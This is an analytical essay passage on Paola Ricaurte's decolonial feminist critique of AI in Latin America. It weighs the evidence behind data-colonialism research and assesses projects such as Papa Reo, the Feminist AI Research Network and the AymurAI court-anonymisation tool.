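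There is more evidence on how widely governments use such systems. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the Brazilian think tank Coding Rights mapped public-sector projects in Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay for its study *Not My AI*. The study mainly found that machines do not erase biases and inequalities. But Joana Varón, who co-wrote it, also wrote a chapter of *Resisting Data Colonialism*, and both Coding Rights and Derechos Digitales campaign on digital rights. Their research is often the only detailed account of these systems, because governments publish so little. But campaigners have good reason to study the systems that worry them most, so their cases are a poor guide to how the average system performs.

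### What people told researchers

Studies of system design leave out the people the systems affect. In *Subordinated by the Algorithm*, Morales and Reilly (2023) worked with civic data organisations in five Latin American countries to study how information systems affect citizens, using data colonialism as their framework. They found material and physiological harm to individuals, divisions within communities, and changes in how citizens imagined their place in society. These findings match fairly closely the harms Ricaurte's theory predicts at the smallest of her three scales, that of individuals and communities.

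Morales and Reilly also found the lens of data colonialism too narrow, and concluded that it needed support from theories that deal with agency, context and the benefits of datafication. Their conclusion carries some weight because they found the lens useful. Salguero's map illustrates all three omissions: a citizen took the initiative, the state's figures were unreliable, and the data served the people they described. In the same year, Ricaurte and her co-authors made a similar argument about agency in their article on the popular theory of algorithms.

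The study's design limits the conclusions it can support. Researchers who look for data colonialism are likely to notice harms that fit the concept, and civic data organisations know more about data than most citizens do. These organisations' experience can establish that a kind of harm occurs and help explain how, but not how common it is or whether it outweighs the benefits that Morales and Reilly wanted theorists to consider.

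*Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, Ricaurte's best-known policy work, drew on more than 200 interviews over two years, according to A+ Alliance's *Our fa+ir colleague is on TIME's TIME100 AI of 2025*. She co-authored the report on gender equality and diversity with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Global Partnership on AI published it in November 2024. Its main recommendation is that governments develop AI policy together with the communities that AI affects most. A companion guide explains how to put the recommendations into practice.

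The word "substantive" in the title distinguishes this kind of equality from formal equality, which requires only the same rule for everyone. Substantive equality also requires that people can benefit from the rule in their actual circumstances. A job-matching system that ranked all applicants lower for gaps in their employment would meet the formal standard but not the substantive one, because it would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The system's designers may not think of this, but the women it ranks would notice quickly, which is a practical reason to consult them.

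Interviews are a good way to discover such problems, but they are less suited to proving that consultation leads to better policy. That would require comparing policies made with and without affected communities. A ministry can also consult people and then ignore them. The A+ Alliance, part of the same feminist AI network as Ricaurte, presents the central message as a "simple but powerful truth". The message is better understood as a democratic principle, which people may accept even where consultation makes no measurable difference to the results. The partnership can only advise, so any effect depends on governments adopting the recommendations.

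### Monitoring the material costs

None of the research so far deals with the mines, power lines and data centres that AI requires, although Ricaurte has complained that debates about bias leave them out. In 2023 she and a group of Latin American human rights activists launched the Feminist Decolonial Coalition for Digital and Environmental Justice. According to the Berkman Klein Center, it aimed to bring together people who defend land and people who defend digital rights. The two groups have often worked separately, even when a data centre concerned both.

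The coalition's research project, Tramas (Spanish for "weaves" or "plots"), uses case studies from across Latin America to examine the effects of AI over its whole life cycle, from the extraction of raw materials onwards. Coding Rights' *Launch of the TRAMAS platform* describes it as action research, meaning that the researchers try to help change a situation as well as study it. They ask who profits from digital technologies, who resists in the territorial conflicts at the far ends of their production chains, and what people can do from their own territories.

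Those questions steer the project towards places already in conflict. That makes sense for a coalition that wants to support communities, and local people often know things about a river or a well that no company reports. Case studies can also trace a chain of effects, for instance from a new data centre to higher electricity demand to a new power line across someone's land. But they cannot show how often data centres lead to conflict, because a data centre that a town accepted without protest would probably not become a case.

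The Latin America Data Center Observatory, which Ricaurte launched in 2026 with support from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, could fill this gap. The Berkman Klein Center calls it the first regional initiative to investigate, document and monitor the effects of data centres on human rights and the environment. Academics, activists, artists, environmentalists and communities take part. Berkman Klein's description covers the Observatory's aims and membership but includes no findings or details of how members will collect data.

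If the Observatory relied on press reports, as Salguero did, it would mostly find data centres that had already caused a dispute. A fuller register would use building permits and electricity connections to list every data centre in a country, and would record each one's water use and source, power use, permanent jobs and complaints from residents. Comparing water use before and after construction, and with that of nearby farms and mines, would show how much of a local shortage the data centre had caused. Ricaurte's claim that AI contributes to deaths by damaging the places where people live needs evidence of this kind.

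## Feminist and decolonial alternatives and the networks that build them

Ricaurte's "Artificial Intelligence and the Feminist Decolonial Imagination", a 2022 essay in the online magazine Bot Populi, set out what people might build instead of hegemonic AI. At the time, the Feminist AI Research Network, whose Latin American and Caribbean hub she leads, had not yet shared any results. It has since funded several tools, one of which courts in Argentina now use.

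### Questions for any AI system

Ricaurte asks who collects the data, about whom and why, who designs the algorithms and for whom, and who benefits. She also asks what purpose the automation serves, which ideas of gender, race, class and justice it reinforces, what vision of the future it promotes, and what harm comes with it. Asking these questions about Brazil's job-matching service draws attention to Microsoft's access to jobseekers' data, which a test of the system's accuracy would not cover.

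The questions come with no threshold for going ahead, so two people could give identical answers and still disagree about whether to proceed. The list also has no question about whether anyone needs the system. Members of the network's projects discussed this with invited experts in early 2023. According to Derechos Digitales' *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence*, the data scientist Maia Numerosky urged teams to stop and decide whether an AI system was necessary.

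Large technology companies respond to public concern by publishing ethical principles. Ricaurte regards most of these as narrow technical fixes for problems that are also social, and often as "ethics washing", a show of ethics that changes little. She has a higher opinion of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021, because it covers AI from design to disposal and pays attention to gender equality, cultural diversity and the environment. But she doubts that any framework will be put into practice unless it deals with who holds power.

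Ricaurte told Aguiar (2024), in *Feminismos descoloniais e inteligência artificial*, that international principles mostly reflect the views of industrialised countries and that companies lobby hard over the wording. She said binding regulation therefore has to back up the principles.

### Papa Reo and the guardianship of data

The essay's main example is Papa Reo, a New Zealand language platform run by the charity Te Hiku Media. Five Māori tribes (iwi) in the country's Far North own the charity, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. Papa Reo began as a radio station's effort to transcribe speech automatically. Te Hiku developed a Māori transcription tool with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, and then a synthetic Māori voice, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Papa Reo is meant to let other small Indigenous communities make their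 own speech tools.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts, so whoever controls the recordings has a say in who can build one. To exercise that control, Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku describes itself as the data's caretaker, so it may not sell recordings to the highest bidder as an owner could. Decisions about the data must respect its *mana* (spiritual power) and that of the people it comes from, and any benefit should return to them.

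For Ricaurte, this makes data a common good of the community. In practice, guardianship still relies on ownership law, much as free software licences do. Te Hiku can refuse a company permission to use the recordings only because somebody holds legal rights in them.

The danger to the Māori language is a better reason for the project than the one Ricaurte gives. Only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak the language fluently, according to the IEEE Spectrum article that Pam (2026) quotes in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values*, and reviving it is central to Te Hiku's work. Ricaurte lists the Māori among peoples who do not speak English, which is a poor reason because nearly all of them do.

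Her remark that such a project might not interest large technology companies is also out of date. ChatGPT now writes fluent Māori, in the standard form used in schools and on national television. Te Hiku's licence can protect Te Hiku's own recordings, but it could not keep the language out of commercial models.

Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), a repost of the same article. These figures probably measure the share of words recognised correctly. The article also describes a newer voice model developed outside Te Hiku by Keegan, who is discussing its guardianship with three tribes and does not want to release it publicly or leave it with a university. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a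 year.

Papa Reo has had steadier support. New Zealand's government announced a $13 million investment in October 2019, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*. This main grant runs for seven years from 2020, so it is due to end around 2027. The government has since backed another project, which uses Te Hiku's transcription tools to bring Māori knowledge into climate research, according to MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*. Papa Reo is therefore good evidence that a community can build competitive tools and set the terms for their use, but weaker evidence that it can do so without state support.

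### Tequiology

Ricaurte connects Māori guardianship with *tequio*, the work that people in many Indigenous communities in Mexico do together for a shared purpose, such as building a school or clearing land. Andean communities have a similar practice called *minga*, and Brazilians have *mutirão*. The Mixe linguist and activist Yásnaya Aguilar coined "tequiology" for technology made through this kind of shared labour. For example, villagers might put up an antenna together, take turns maintaining it and let every household use it.

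Ricaurte told Aguiar that Aguilar was not imagining a utopia, because practices like these have sustained peoples and territories for a very long time. That is a fair reply to the objection that people will not work on such terms, but it doesn't show how widely tequio could be used. Tequio supplies labour, but the villagers would still have to buy the antenna. It also works best among neighbours who can see who turned up, whereas strangers can use software for years without anyone knowing that they owe work in return.

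### Three traps, and a change of mind about openness

In November 2025 Ricaurte gave a short talk on plural knowledge at a conference in Bengaluru, which Bot Populi published later that month. She began by noting that Spanish has a plural for "knowledge", *conocimientos*, while her English spellchecker marks "knowledges" as a mistake. She focused on epistemicide, the systematic killing, silencing or devaluing of a people's way of knowing. She links it to genocide and ecocide because, in her view, knowledge, the people who hold it and the places they care for survive or disappear together. She proposes pluriversality as an alternative.

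She warned of three traps, including universality and monoculture. Universality is the habit of treating the coloniser's view of the world as everyone's. Monoculture results when the same few technologies serve the whole planet, which she compared to planting a single crop everywhere.

Ricaurte considers the usual remedy of adding more Indigenous languages to the training data inadequate because she agrees with Aguilar that a language is a "cognitive territory", a world that translation cannot fully convey. On this view, ChatGPT could write faultless Māori and still reason with concepts from English-language websites. She offered no evidence that it does, but researchers could test this by asking fluent speakers and the model the same questions about, say, land or kinship, and having other speakers compare the answers.

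The third trap, openness, is the most surprising, given her years in the free software and Wikimedia movements. She recalled that she and others had fought for open knowledge because capitalism profited from closing it off. They also hoped openness would make their own knowledge visible. With AI, a volunteer who writes an encyclopedia article under an open licence now also supplies free material for a company's next model, which the company may then charge the volunteer to use.

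Ricaurte did not call for closing everything, because she also fears the loss of knowledge that nobody records. An archive keeps a language from being forgotten but also makes it easier to take. The kaitiakitanga licence is one practical compromise. Sofía Trejo, who worked on a network project with Indigenous-language interpreters in Mexico, described another to Derechos Digitales. Her team discussed with each community what it meant to share something with one person or with the world, and let the community decide.

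Ricaurte also doubts that a new business model would be enough, because she thinks the underlying problem is Western racial supremacy, which continually makes capitalism more efficient in new ways. This is the weakest step in the talk. Chinese companies also train models on open text, and Western supremacy does not obviously explain that. A simpler explanation is that any company will use valuable material it can get for free. If so, business models and licences matter more than she allows.

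### The Manyfesto and the Feminist AI Research Network

From 2020 to 2021 Ricaurte co-chaired the Decolonial AI Manyfesto with Sabelo Mhlambi and Jessica Fjeld, two other fellows at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A collective wrote it, as the A+ Alliance states, although TecScience calls Ricaurte its author. The signatories oppose Western-centric bias in technology, but the document does not commit anyone to building anything. According to the Berkman Klein Center, they define it as "a provocation, a question, an opening, a dance".

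The Feminist AI Research Network was set up to build these alternatives. It belongs to the A+ Alliance, a coalition founded in 2019 by two civil society groups, Women at the Table and Ciudadanía Inteligente. Women at the Table and the Costa Rica Institute of Technology led the alliance during the network's first phase, from 2021 to 2024, with regional hubs in Mexico, Thailand and Egypt. Ricaurte runs the Latin American and Caribbean hub from Tecnológico de Monterrey.

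The money came from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), whose *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion* lists a grant of 2 million Canadian dollars over 36 months. Split equally among the three regions, that would be about 220,000 dollars per region per year, before administrative costs.

Teams competed for grants through open calls. A+ Alliance's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) required a team that wanted to build a prototype to have a social scientist, a technologist, community organisers and a municipality to test it with. Projects could pass through three six-month stages: a research paper, a prototype developed in conversation with its users, and a pilot with a university or public body. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues report in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist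 AI* that a scientific committee approved projects in the first two years and a coordination committee in the last. Teams received half the money at the start and the other half once the institute had checked their work.

A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* (2025) lists nine projects that ended as papers, four that reached the prototype stage and five that reached a pilot. Four of the five pilots were AI tools, and the other was a human rights course and toolbox. That is a respectable result for a programme of this size, though a pilot does not prove that a tool works.

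Estrada and colleagues, who managed the funds in Costa Rica, report that they had to budget in colones, although they received Canadian dollars and paid most teams in US dollars. They redid the accounts several times as the funder changed its instructions on exchange rates. Costa Rican law required contracts in Spanish, which delayed teams elsewhere. IDRC held back the last 15% until it had approved the final report, so the institute needed a loan to cover the gap.

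Village associations often can't borrow money as a university can, so the groups the network most wants to reach are the least able to wait for a payment. The timetable causes a similar problem, because a competitive call with six-month stages requires nearly the opposite of how the interpreters' project worked. Karla Prudencio, who worked on that project, told Derechos Digitales that her team went to communities only when the communities called. She found it hard to fund work that put the process before the results.

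The network is in a second phase, from 2025 to 2027, and its Latin American part will award US$500,000 over two years. The Berkman Klein Center names IDRC as the supporter. The money probably comes from the grant described in IDRC's *CIAIRN*, which provides about C$2.3 million over 24 months for a global network that includes Latin American institutions. The Asian hub opened a call for prototypes in April 2026, according to IT for Change's *Inclusive AI Research Network*.

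### AymurAI in the courts

AymurAI, the network's first pilot, collects data on gender-based violence from court rulings. Its name comes from the Quechua word for "harvest". Rulings contain details that official statistics leave out, but courts can't publish them until someone removes the names and addresses, which court staff rarely have time to do.

A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* describes how a member of staff would use the software. She loads the previous day's rulings, and the software marks details that could identify someone and proposes a neutral label for each. She accepts or rejects each suggestion and adds anything it missed. The software also fills in a database with the type of violence, its frequency, the scene, whether children were present, and the social and economic circumstances of the people involved. According to IRCAI's *AymurAI*, the software combines named entity recognition,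 which uses a trained model to label words by category, such as person or place, with regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns. A pattern can easily find identity numbers, which always have the same form, but not surnames.

DataGénero, an Argentine observatory of gender data, began the work in March 2022 with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. Yasmín Quiroga, one of the observatory's founders, was also the court's secretary, according to DataGénero. Having an insider from the start helps explain how the project got court records that outsiders seldom see, and it may be hard to repeat elsewhere. The project's other members included the data scientist Ivana Feldfeber, the interaction design researcher Marianela Ciolfi Felice and the software group Collective.ai.

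The team's paper on the feminist labour that went into the tool won a Best Paper award in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. According to the abstract on the AymurAI website, the paper is a collaborative autoethnography, meaning that the researchers analysed their own experience. This method is well suited to documenting work that usually goes unrecorded, but it cannot replace an outside evaluation of the software.

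The software has spread since the pilot. DataGénero's description of the prototype mentions only Court 10, so the A+ Alliance's statement that all the city's criminal courts published rulings through AymurAI probably describes a plan. By September 2025 the city's public guardianship office was using it, as were courts in the provinces of Chubut, Entre Ríos and Misiones and in Chile, according to the minutes of the city's judicial council, Consejo de la Magistratura's *Acta reunion del Comite IA 24 de septiembre* (2025). Civic Tech Field Guide's *Aymurai* adds the province of Córdoba. The council now has its own adapted version, whose manual, Consejo de la Magistratura's *Manual de uso AymurAI V2.0* (2026), was updated in August 2026. Adoption by a judicial council is a considerable success for a feminist organisation's prototype, although it does not show how many court staff use the software.

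The software's accuracy is unclear. DataGénero's *AymurAI* warns that the model learned from one Argentine criminal court's records and may not work well under other legal systems, but gives no accuracy figure. Even a low error rate could matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software caught 99 of every 100 identifying details and a ruling contained 50 of them. If the misses were independent, about 40% of such rulings would still expose at least one name or address. A single exposed detail could endanger a victim, so the council's rules require a person to check every ruling.

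CIPPEC's *IA en el sistema judicial* (2026), a study of AI in Argentine justice, found that AI can improve anonymisation and statistics in courts with reliable data, traceable procedures and effective human supervision, but tends to make existing problems worse in courts without them.

AymurAI's data cover only cases that reached a ruling, and judges decide which of those count as gender-based violence, much as prosecutors decide which killings enter Mexico's feminicide figures. Software cannot remove these limits, which matter most for the A+ Alliance's suggestion that machine learning might one day use the data to find patterns that lead to feminicide. Such a model would learn from violence that had come before the courts, which is the weakness Ricaurte fears in Chile's Alerta Niñez. AymurAI is better suited to examining the courts than to predicting crimes.

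### Two smaller projects

Ricaurte told TecScience about a Mexican project that worked with the Yaqui people on a tool to monitor their territory, especially its water, so that they could manage it better. The A+ Alliance lists a Mexican prototype on AI and natural resources, which may be the same project. Unlike AymurAI, the Yaqui tool would give data to the people who live with the problem. But a community with accurate data on a falling river may still have no power over whoever is pumping water from it.

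Ricaurte developed Tecnoafecciones in 2024 with the Mexican organisation Sursiendo. It offers workshops, teaching materials and public campaigns on the social and environmental effects of technology, but does not build AI.

### Whether small tools can change who holds power

Ricaurte's theory describes global power over chips, data centres, models and data, while the network has a few pilot projects and a budget that would barely pay a small team of engineers. Its tools depend to varying degrees on the industry she criticises.

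AymurAI depends least on large technology companies. It runs without an internet connection, its code is free for anyone to use, and the court's data stay closed. According to the judicial council's minutes, courts using it need not pass their data to commercial AI models. None of the four stages in Ricaurte's 2019 model (collection, storage, analysis and use) has to involve a large technology company. The open code and closed data also partly address her worry about openness, since a company can copy the program but not the victims' files. AymurAI still relies on computers made with imported chips and mined metals.

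Other projects have less choice of infrastructure. The Argentine tool E.D.I.A., which lets experts on discrimination check language models for stereotypes without programming, runs on Hugging Face, a commercial platform for sharing AI models. The Chilean chatbot SOF+IA, which advises women on online harassment, uses generative AI, and few groups with a small grant could train a capable generative model from scratch. Derechos Digitales recommends infrastructure that big technology companies do not operate, but only "whenever possible".

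Ricaurte has criticised the habit of discussing AI in terms of bias, yet her network funded E.D.I.A., a tool for detecting bias. The pilot's plan to train 500 Argentine secondary school teachers to use it partly justifies the funding, because it spreads the ability to question commercial models well beyond the people who build them.

The network proposes a political solution to the problem of scale. Ricaurte told Aguiar that people should take over the means of production, meaning infrastructure, data, models and knowledge, through public and community institutions. She cited the network, which has more than 80 women, as evidence that this is not utopian, but said it would remain an isolated case without regional policies on science, education, work and culture. The network can use its tools to show a ministry that an alternative works and to train people to run it, but the tools are not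 enough on their own. It is unclear whether Latin American governments will jointly pay for such alternatives, and Ricaurte told TecScience that the region still lacks a shared vision for AI.

Even public funding would not answer an objection that Ricaurte quotes in her 2022 essay. It comes from Not My AI, a project by Coding Rights and the researcher Paz Peña. The project's creators write that they do not believe in fair, ethical or inclusive AI if automated systems fail to account for the inequalities in the lives they manage, and that "transparency is not enough if power imbalances are not taken into account." AymurAI does take them into account, since its makers started from the courts' failure to record violence against women. But a judge could publish every ruling in anonymised form and still disbelieve the women who testify. The database would make that pattern easier to prove, though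 someone with power over the courts would still have to act on it.
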